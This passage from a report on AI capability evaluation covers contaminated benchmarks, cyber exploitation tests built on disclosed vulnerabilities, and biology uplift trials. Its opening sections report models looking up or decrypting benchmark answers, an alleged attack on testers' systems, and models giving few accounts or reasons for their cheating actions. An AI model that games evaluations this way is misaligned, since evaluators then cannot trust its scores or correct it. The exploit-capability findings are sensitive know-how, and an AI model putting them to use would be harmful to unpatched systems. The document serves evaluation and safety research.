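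Anthropic then improved its detection of unintended solutions, a broader group that includes simpler leaks. It flagged 11 questions from a run with a team of Opus 4.6 agents, blocked the sources of the leaks and had the model try those questions again, and the model got eight right. The BrowseComp score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that model got only five right on the second try, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. A model that looked up an answer may therefore have been able to find it without the leak, as the more capable of these two models usually was.

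The corrected scores leave out the skill a model needs to recognise a test and decrypt its answers. BrowseComp doesn't measure that skill, but a safety team would want to know about it. In a cyber test, a model's attack on the tester's own systems may be better evidence of danger than the flag the attack was meant to obtain.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a case of this kind, though the models' aim is disputed. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI's first account described the models reaching an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scoring system.

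### Keeping answers out and finding the ones that get in

The first remedy is to use private tasks, since a model cannot look up a solution that nobody has published. But Angulo and colleagues list five routes by which answers can reach a model, and they argue that keeping the test private closes only one. For example, a private question about a genetic disease may come from a published case report, which may have been in the model's training data. A model can also find private answers if the tester leaves them in the test environment. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check, and they stop being private if someone posts them.

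For public tests, the next remedy is to block sites that carry the answers. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam included Hugging Face, the exam's own site, several homework sites and individual forum posts. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also filters search queries and results, so the agent doesn't see an answer in the preview of a page it cannot open. No list is complete, however. After Anthropic published Opus 4.6's score on the exam, a better detector found three more cases of the model looking up answers.

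Blocking websites that hold leaked answers can also remove help that real users would have. Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, hold useful software and documentation as well as leaked answers. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets models in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. A stricter option than allowing approved sites is to let models search only a frozen corpus, which is a fixed set of saved documents.

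Because some leaks will get past any block, testers also need to review transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript. Each model receives the task's intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating with examples. It rates each suspected case with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. Flags are hidden in many different ways, and without the intended solution the models often misclassified legitimate solutions as cheating.

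Pang and colleagues use a two-step check that takes fewer resources. A program first looks for suspicious web addresses and queries, then a model judges whether the retrieved page closely matches the question. Requiring both signs of a leak avoids counting pages that only mention a benchmark, but it misses leaks on sites the program does not look for.

Reviewers, like live monitors, need to check what the model did rather than rely on its own account. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

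Clear rules make the review easier. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Giving clearer instructions across its tests reduced false alarms. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as protection, because instructions work only if the tested model obeys them.

The last remedy is to report the score both with and without the lookups. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks (60%) and reviewers find that it looked up five of the solutions. If the tester marks those five as failures, the score is 50%. If the tester instead blocks the leaked pages and the model solves three of the five, the score is 56%.

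The 56% is the best estimate of what the model can do without the leaks, although the second attempt gives the model a slight advantage. Marking every lookup wrong is reasonable for a public ranking because it removes any benefit from cheating, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it can make a model look safer than it is. When a rerun is impossible, the tester can report a range of 50% to 60%.

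### When a lookup counts as ability

Lookups can be part of the ability being tested, although this section has so far treated them as errors to remove. A model that consults instructions may still be able to complete the task, and a real attacker may also find a published walkthrough. If the tester removes every lookup, the result may describe attackers without internet access, who are rare.

CAISI considers a lookup contamination if it gives the model information beyond what the tester intended and "what would be available in the realistic setting" that the test represents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) similarly holds that the test's specification determines whether querying the web is valid. The tester therefore has to decide what real task the test represents.

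Copying a flag, the secret string that proves someone has broken in, never counts as evidence of ability, because a real company does not publish one. The fixes o3 looked up on SWE-bench don't count either, because a programmer repairing a new bug has no existing fix to copy. Solutions that draw on manuals and general guides do count, since anyone can use that material. CAISI saw models consult it in its cyber tests and treated this as legitimate.

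Whether a test should count a solution that the model looked up in a walkthrough depends on what the exercise represents. If it represents breaking into a company's own unpublished software, the solution should not count, because a real attacker would have no walkthrough. If it represents attacking widely used software with a known flaw that many owners have not fixed, attackers may well have a published guide, and using one is part of the ability the test should measure.

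Wang and colleagues' results include a similar case outside security. The search agent Valyu had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of published medical papers. Finding the paper invalidates the result if the test is meant to measure how well a model answers questions that no study has settled, but not if it is meant to measure how well a model helps doctors find existing research, because finding the paper is then the task.

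Testers may also choose to make a test more restrictive than real use. In one of CAISI's tests, models have to exploit a known software flaw. They are allowed to download and read the software's source code, but not to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. A model that succeeds has shown it can write an attack without one to copy. An attacker might still succeed with a model that fails, because attackers can look up the material CAISI forbids. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for finding the upper end of a model's abilities.

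A tester who has to advise on a release should decide how to count looked-up answers before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model could dismiss each worrying success as a lookup. A model that reaches the capability threshold only when realistic lookups count has still reached it, because the threshold concerns what users could do.

Uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do with the web alone, is a separate question. The model adds little if the person could find and follow the same walkthrough with an ordinary search engine, and more if the person could not have understood the guide or adapted it to a different target without the model. The test score alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the tester needs a comparison group of people who have the web but not the model.

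The realistic setting also changes after release as new material appears online. If someone publishes a working attack on widely used software, a model that finds and applies it has become more dangerous. The model's score may rise just as much if someone publishes the test answers, but that doesn't make it more dangerous.

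## Cyber tests that supply or withhold vulnerability information

When software makers fix a security flaw, they publish material that helps attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Makers who learn of a vulnerability release a patch, a code change that removes it, and usually an advisory, a short public notice of what was wrong. Many system owners take weeks or months to install the patch. Until they do, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

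A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. An N-day, which some researchers call a one-day, is a vulnerability that the makers have disclosed and patched but that still exists on machines that haven't been updated.

Vulnerabilities are useful for studying capability drift because their disclosures are dated. Suppose a developer tests a model in March on a router with an undiscovered flaw, and the model fails to break in. In June the manufacturer publishes a patch, which the same model can now read, and it may succeed. A tester can imitate this by running the same task without the disclosure and then with it. The difference in performance is a retrieval gain, except that the tester gives the model the documents instead of making it find them.

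### GPT-4 and the public description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could exploit 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, mostly web applications, with and without a description of each flaw. Most descriptions came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue of disclosed flaws. In both conditions, GPT-4 ran in a simple scaffold with a terminal, a code interpreter and web access. With five attempts at each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it.

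The 80-point gap between GPT-4's scores with and without the vulnerability description is too large to be chance, even with 15 flaws. Memory doesn't explain the high score, because 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those (82%). It also didn't give up much sooner without the description, since the average number of steps differed by only 14%.

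The vulnerability description seems to have helped GPT-4 both find flaws and exploit them. Without it, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description may have helped with the attack by supplying a missing detail or by giving the agent a reason to persist with the right idea.

The 87% figure includes every flaw the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. On average, a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Because the agent could search the web, it may also have found published exploits for some of the flaws, as models have done in other cyber tests. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws, even with the description. If retrieved information doesn't improve a model's score, the model may therefore be too weak to use it, and its successor may be able to.

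### A much smaller gap on CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. With five attempts, the agents exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities when given no description and up to 25% when given one. The paper's introduction contradicts this, giving 13% as the best result *with* the description. The two maximums may also come from different scaffolds, so the 12-point difference isn't necessarily what any one agent would gain by retrieving the description.

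Even so, 12 points is far less than 80, and the studies' designs explain much of the difference. Fang and colleagues counted a success only if GPT-4 exploited the flaw they had chosen. Zhu and colleagues set eight goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator, and accepted any route to any of them, which makes it easier to succeed without a description. One of their scaffolds also included a standard program that automatically looks for database flaws, which can provide some of the information that a description would.

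The score with the description also limits the gap, since an agent that solves 25% of the tasks with help can gain at most 25 percentage points from it. Zhu and colleagues chose only critical flaws, whose descriptions were often brief, and stopped each run after 30 rounds. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had taken an average of 49 steps on one WordPress flaw.

One scaffold, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found in its logs that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones in the descriptions. A description can therefore lead an agent away from an easier target. Successes without a description still count, because an attacker can ignore an unhelpful advisory.

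The score without a description also depends on elicitation. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, reports that a team of agents could exploit flaws without a description, whereas earlier single agents had trouble exploring many possibilities and planning ahead. GPT-4 may therefore have failed without the description partly because of weak elicitation, in which case the 80-point difference would overstate how much the description helps a well-equipped attacker.

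### Benchmarks that vary the information

Several newer benchmarks let the tester choose how much the model learns about a flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 vulnerabilities and defined four levels of information:

- **Level 0:** the vulnerable source code only.
- **Level 1:** the code and a written description of the flaw.
- **Level 2:** also a crash report that shows where the program failed.
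- **Level 3:** also the patch and the repaired code.

The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Success proves that it can trigger the flaw, but not that it can use the flaw to take control.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports tests only at level 1, on the grounds that it is the most realistic level and that higher levels leak parts of the solution. That makes sense if the test represents a developer with a bug report. But an attacker could get some of the leaked information from a real patch, and a study of drift should measure the effect of having it. Level 3 isn't quite right for that purpose, because it includes a crash report that the benchmark's builders made with a working input, which an attacker may not have. The difference between results at levels 3 and 0 could therefore overstate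 the value of a patch to an attacker.

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar sequence that starts with the CVE text and adds database entries, security advisories and related code. Stanford AI Lab's BountyBench also sets difficulty by how much information the agent gets about the flaw, from none to a specific vulnerability.

Testers can better find out what each piece of information contributes by supplying or withholding it independently than by adding pieces in cumulative steps. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks that let the tester do this with the flaw's description, its patch and an input that triggers it. The patch is withheld by default, and the agents cannot reach the wider web.

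In ExploitGym's main runs, Claude Mythos Preview took control of the target in 226 tasks, but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 took control in 210 tasks and used the assigned flaw in 120. ExploitGym counts only attacks that use the assigned flaw, which allows a fair comparison between agents. A safety team that counted the same way would leave out 69 successful attacks by Claude Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5.

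ExploitGym also notes that agents may already have information about flaws in older software versions. Withholding a flaw's description does not simulate a zero-day if the model was trained on the advisory.

### What a patch adds, and what the text adds

Two studies from 2026 ran the same tasks with different amounts of information. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the patches for 100 flaws in the kernel, the core of Linux, that researchers had already exploited for a Google reward programme. It then repeated the tasks without the commit message, the programmer's explanation of the change. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used compiled programs without their source code, which is how most commercial software reaches its users. It withheld the patched program from one set of runs and added a written description to another.

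| Study | Model | Information added | Tasks | Result counted | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Commit message, on top of the patch | 100 | Crash | 39 | 56 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex | Commit message, on top of the patch | 100 | Crash | 36 | 47 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 20 | Crash | 55 | 90 |
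| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 20 | Exploit | 10 | 25 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Description, on top of the patched program | 50 | Crash | 90 | 86 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Description, on top of the patched program | 50 | Exploit | 24 | 20 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Description, on top of the patched program | 50 | Crash | 64 | 70 |

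The 17-point gain from commit messages is probably not due to chance. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 23 of the flaws only with the message and six only without it, so the standard error is about 5 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 27. The gain depended on what the message contained. Thirteen messages did not mention any flaw that someone could trigger, and removing them made no difference overall. Success fell by 19 points when the removed message had mentioned the flaw but given no instructions.

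Memorization seems to have contributed little to the results. The model triggered 59% of the flaws patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a difference that could be due to chance.

CyberBinGym comes closest of these studies to measuring drift directly, because the agents without the patched program knew nothing about the flaw. The gain in crashes is probably real. Exploits rose only from two tasks to five, and three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. In another part of the study, GPT-5.6 attempted 20 tasks three times each. It exploited 11.7% of them in an average attempt and 25.0% in at least one of the three. If these were the same 20 tasks, an average attempt with the patch did hardly better than the 10% without it.

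The transcripts give some independent support. Wijayadi and colleagues examined all 26 successful exploits from their main runs and found that in 17, something in the patch led the agent directly to the flaw it used. In seven more, the patch influenced the search without revealing the flaw the agent used. In several of those seven, the agent rejected the patched flaw as too weak to be useful and looked for a better one.

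It is less clear why a description added nothing for GPT-5.6 when commit messages had helped GPT-5.1. A stronger model may be able to infer the description's contents from the patch. The small gain for the weaker Kimi K3 fits this explanation, though that gain was only three tasks. Another possible reason is that the agents in CyberBinGym could run both versions and compare them. Under either explanation, the value of one document depends on what else the model has, so testers cannot measure each document's gain separately and add them up.

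### Anthropic's study of recent patches

In June 2026, Anthropic's security researchers published the most detailed study of recent N-days, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude models on 18 security patches for Firefox and 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel. They switched off the models' safeguards and supplied all the documents offline.

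The Firefox flaws were in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model got the public source-code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory, the original bug report and the programmers' own test for the flaw. Each model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access, and could use up to 3 million tokens per attempt.

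The models first had to produce a crash that occurred only in the old version. With three attempts per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 did this for two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 crashes within 40 minutes. In a longer experiment with 50 attempts per flaw, it triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

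The models then had three attempts at each exploit, starting from those crashes. A program checked that the exploit could read a secret file outside the engine's reach, and that it worked only in the old version. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other two models produced none.

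Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Xiao and colleagues supplied the compiled code from before and after the patch, Microsoft's public debugging information and the advisory, all of which an attacker would have had on the day of the patch. They also supplied the output of standard analysis tools, which had taken about two hours to prepare. The models worked on a real copy of Windows with no network access, and had to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine.

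Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 crashed the system through 13 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 through 15 and Mythos Preview through 18. Mythos Preview's first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, for about $2,200 in fees. It then built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built one, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to crash the system and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

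The reported times somewhat understate how long an attacker would need. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues took the fastest successful attempt and timed it from when that attempt began, so "eight exploits in 12 hours" assumes that an attacker works on all the flaws at once. But the Firefox count may be too low, because 3 million tokens is far below the 50 million at which the models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving.

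A more basic problem for measuring drift is that every run included the patch. The study therefore shows what the models could do with documents that appeared after their training, but not how much those documents added. Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the Windows flaws with the patch, but without it the model might have exploited none of them or found several on its own.

A model may be able to exploit a flaw without being given a description of it. In another set of tests, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The contracts' flaws became known only after the models' training ended, and the models got no description of them. Given eight attempts, Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Smart contracts are far smaller than the Windows kernel, so the result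 doesn't directly apply to it, but it shows that testers can't assume a model would score zero without the disclosure.

Cheng and colleagues also ran ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of them. This benchmark also gives every model the patch, so it has the same gap.

### A test built around the day of disclosure

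These studies suggest a way to measure how much drift comes from newly published vulnerability information. The tester uses flaws that became public between the end of the model's training data and the test date as stand-ins for flaws that will become public after release. That period was about three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Tests need recent flaws because with older ones it is hard to separate what a model looks up from what it remembers from training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark scores, notes that ExploitBench's flaws all date from 2024 or later, which still leaves plenty of time for write-ups to enter a newer model's training data. That may be one reason Astra did so much worse on the version with the newest flaws.

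For each flaw, the tester assembles a packet of what an outsider could have obtained on the day of disclosure, leaving out anything published later, such as researchers' write-ups and exploits. The packet should contain everything public that day, including any advisory or programmer's test, because omissions make the simulated attacker weaker than a real one. The packet is small and the tester knows what belongs in it, so the model does not need live web access, which has caused serious problems in cyber tests.

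The model then attempts every flaw under four conditions: with neither the advisory nor the patch, with the advisory alone, with the patch alone, and with both. Everything else stays the same. Anthropic's study did not include the first condition. The runs with only the advisory or only the patch show whether a short advisory is enough by itself, which matters when a company announces a flaw before most customers can get the fix.

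Each run needs two scores, one for exploiting the assigned flaw and one for taking control of the target by any route. The first isolates how much the disclosed information helps. The second is closer to the actual danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

The test also needs more flaws than most of these studies used. Suppose a model exploits 20% of the flaws only with the patch and 5% only without it, for a gain of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that gain from luck at the usual 5% level, the tester needs

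*number of flaws ≈ (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.25 − 0.15²))² / 0.15² ≈ 85*

where 0.25 is the share of flaws with different results and 0.15 is the gain. Anthropic's 21 Windows flaws came from two months of patches, so a tester might have to combine several products or repeat each attempt many times.

A model's score with the patch is useful even before anyone subtracts its score without the patch. Each patch becomes less useful to attackers as owners install it, but Microsoft publishes new ones every month, so a released model will nearly always have some recent disclosures to work from. A developer can therefore treat the score with a fresh patch as the model's ordinary ability to attack software that owners have been slow to update, and plan for that ability at release.

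### What people can do with the same patch

When a test gives a model a patch, the model's score partly reflects public information. Defenders can install the patch, and human attackers can study it. Wijayadi and colleagues cite work from 2008, long before language models could help, that generated exploits from patches automatically. If skilled attackers would have had an exploit within a day anyway, a model that produces one in an hour helps them less than its score suggests.

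Defenders are mostly concerned with how soon an exploit arrives. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's automatic update service as an example of fairly fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and it forces a restart on day 11. An exploit ready the evening the patch is released can be used against nearly all of those machines, but after day 11 it is of little use against them.

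Xiao and colleagues cite two sources to show how slow human attackers used to be: WannaCry, a 2017 attack that came 59 days after the patch, and a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. These dates are a weak comparison for Anthropic's times because they come from different flaws and an attacker may have had an exploit long before using it. Anthropic's times also cover only writing the exploit, not finding targets or avoiding detection.

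Estimates of human effort vary widely. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert needs half an hour per vulnerability at $50 an hour, which made GPT-4 2.8 times cheaper at $8.80 per exploit. In *CVE-Bench*, setting up and reproducing one vulnerability took 5 to 24 hours of human work. At the same hourly rate, that would cost $250 to $1,200, and GPT-4 would look 28 to 136 times cheaper. The flaws were different and the longer times include setup, but the cost comparison depends more on the estimate of human effort than on the model.

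At the same rate of $50 an hour, Mythos Preview's $2,000 Windows exploits each cost about as much as one week of an expert's time, though real specialists probably charge much more. The larger change may be that a buyer can start 21 such jobs at once without finding 21 specialists.

Pu and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between an AI agent and a non-AI method that started from the same kind of patch. The non-AI method, SyzDirect, is a program that tests the changed part of the Linux kernel with many generated inputs. Its creators had reported that it triggered 42 of 100 flaws in at least one of ten runs, taking 11.7 hours on average when it succeeded. The AI agent triggered 57 of the 85 flaws from that set that Pu and colleagues could rebuild, in an average of 17 minutes. The agent's advantage is large, but it could also read the commit messages, and the two methods ran on different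 machines.

Anthropic's study has no such baseline for people. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. But specialists built the test, prepared the documents and chose the tools, and no novice took part.

To measure uplift, testers would need at least two groups of people, one with the model and one without, given the same patches, time limit and ordinary security tools. They would also need to separate the results for novices and experts. If novices without the model exploit almost nothing, nearly all of the success novices have with it is uplift. An expert might exploit the same flaws either way and only save time by using the model.

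Whether these test results affect a release depends on how the capability threshold is worded. The route to OpenAI's Critical level described earlier requires previously unknown flaws, so a model could turn every new patch into an exploit without reaching Critical by that route. A threshold based on how much harm the model enables would have to count those exploits, after allowing for what people could already do with the patch without the model.

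## Biology tests with documents and internet access

A biology evaluation can measure what a model knows or how much it helps someone who already has internet access. Testers measure knowledge by giving the model questions with known answers, which is quick and cheap. Measuring help can take months, because testers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and compare the results. Search complicates both measurements because it can raise the model's score on a knowledge test and also raises the scores of people who work without the model.

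Nobody can safely let a model or a volunteer attempt the real task, so testers instead use questions about related but harmless facts, written plans, or ordinary laboratory procedures that need similar skills.

### Models trained without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer that publishes a model's weights could make the model safer by training it without dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve medicine or weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only how they filtered the text.

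The filter first searched every document for about 6,200 technical terms and flagged those that contained at least two. A small classifier model then selected which flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 10% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

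To measure the missing knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

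| Closed-book test | Unfiltered model (%) | Filtered models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 34.0–36.8 |
| Each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4–26.8 |
| General knowledge and language, average of four tests | 56.1 | 55.5–57.9 |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests. The filtered models scored close to that when they rated each answer separately, but 9 to 12 points above it on multiple choice. Some knowledge may have got through the filter, or some questions may still have been guessable.

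An attacker who has a model's weights can try to train the filtered-out knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 24,453 expert-selected papers, training for 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Attackers could undo earlier kinds of safeguards, which developers add after training, within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text.

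O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover other fields as well as biology, cost more than $200,000 to build.

### Giving the text back

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what the filtered models could do when given the missing information. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They told it to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Only the open-book test included the abstract.

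The paper charts the results but doesn't list the scores. According to a blog post about the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model scored nearly at chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book test even though the answer was in the prompt. No model resisted when the researchers first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

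A developer that ran only the closed-book test could conclude that the filtered model was safe. That would be true of the model on its own, but not of a product that lets users search or upload papers. Filtering removes knowledge from the weights but leaves the model able to read, so the same model might prove unsafe in an open-book test.

The open-book test has its own limits. EleutherAI compares it to retrieval with perfect results, since every prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading. The models were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and did not search for anything themselves. More importantly, if a question is trivial for anyone holding the abstract, a correct answer shows that the model can read, but not that it could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score on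 a test like WMDP does not prove that a hazardous capability is gone. By the same reasoning, a model with a high open-book score on such questions may still lack the capability.

Later work has mostly tried to make the missing knowledge harder to train back in. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering the text. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the text was only filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because its researchers could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Larger models may lose more from filtering than small ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language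 Models* (2026) cites this result from language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, which are tiny by commercial standards.

These methods make fine-tuning more expensive, but an attacker who supplies documents does not need to fine-tune. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still gives online retrieval as a reason training alone cannot guarantee safety. This matters in practice because *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their training data. A low closed-book score from one of their models may be a poor measure of what the model can do with search.

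### When people have the internet too

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to the importance of their own open-book result. If a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. Uplift trials can test this by giving everyone the internet and only some people the model:

*uplift = success with the web and the model − success with the web alone*

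Suppose a model identifies 30% of plant diseases from photographs without search and 75% with it, a retrieval gain of 45 points. Gardeners with a search engine identify 65%, and those who also have the model identify 75%. The uplift is only 10 points, because the gardeners could find most of the same pages themselves. If the comparison group had no internet and scored 20%, the difference would be 55 points, mostly due to the web.

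The objection assumes that people can find the right document, understand it and apply it. Two trials published in February 2026, one on computers and one in a laboratory, tested how well novices do this with and without models.

### A trial on computers

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task and was randomly assigned to do it with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. All participants could use the web, and those with model access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini Deep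 Research, which searches the web itself.

Over eight sets of tasks, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053, so:

*0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%*

The accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The table shows four of the tasks.

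| Task | Web only (%) | Web and models (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 30.9 |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | −4.8 |

Novices with models also beat experts who had the web but no models on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 22.2%, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 31.0%.

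Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight tests where models did not help, and the only one where Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper. They suggest that this changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting a paper, which novices could apparently do about as well without a model. That explanation would fit the objection by O'Brien and colleagues and would mean that much of the uplift on the other tests came from finding information. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, models sometimes refused, and the models did not automatically get the paper that the participants had.

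It is unclear from participants' own accounts how much of the models' help was retrieval. Nearly all participants (93.5%) used the models for research, but only a quarter rated finding information as the most useful help. Zhang and colleagues think correcting major errors may explain more of the improvement.

Much of the evidence from written questions comes from ten people, and all participants knew when they had a model. A few found exam questions posted online. But the trial may understate what a practised user could do. Models working alone often beat novices who had models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices were poor at getting the models to perform well, and they could improve at this without any change in the models.

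### A trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the help AI models give on written tasks extends to physical laboratory work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the web alone and 77 to use the web plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

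The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus used in research, and measuring RNA. Together they represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only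 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The individual tasks suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also analyzed all five tasks together and estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

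Comparing this 1.4 directly with the 4.16 from the computer trial exaggerates the difference, because 1.4 is a ratio of success rates and 4.16 is a ratio of odds. As a ratio of success rates, the computer trial's result is about 3.5. The difference is still large, but the two trials also used different tasks and people.

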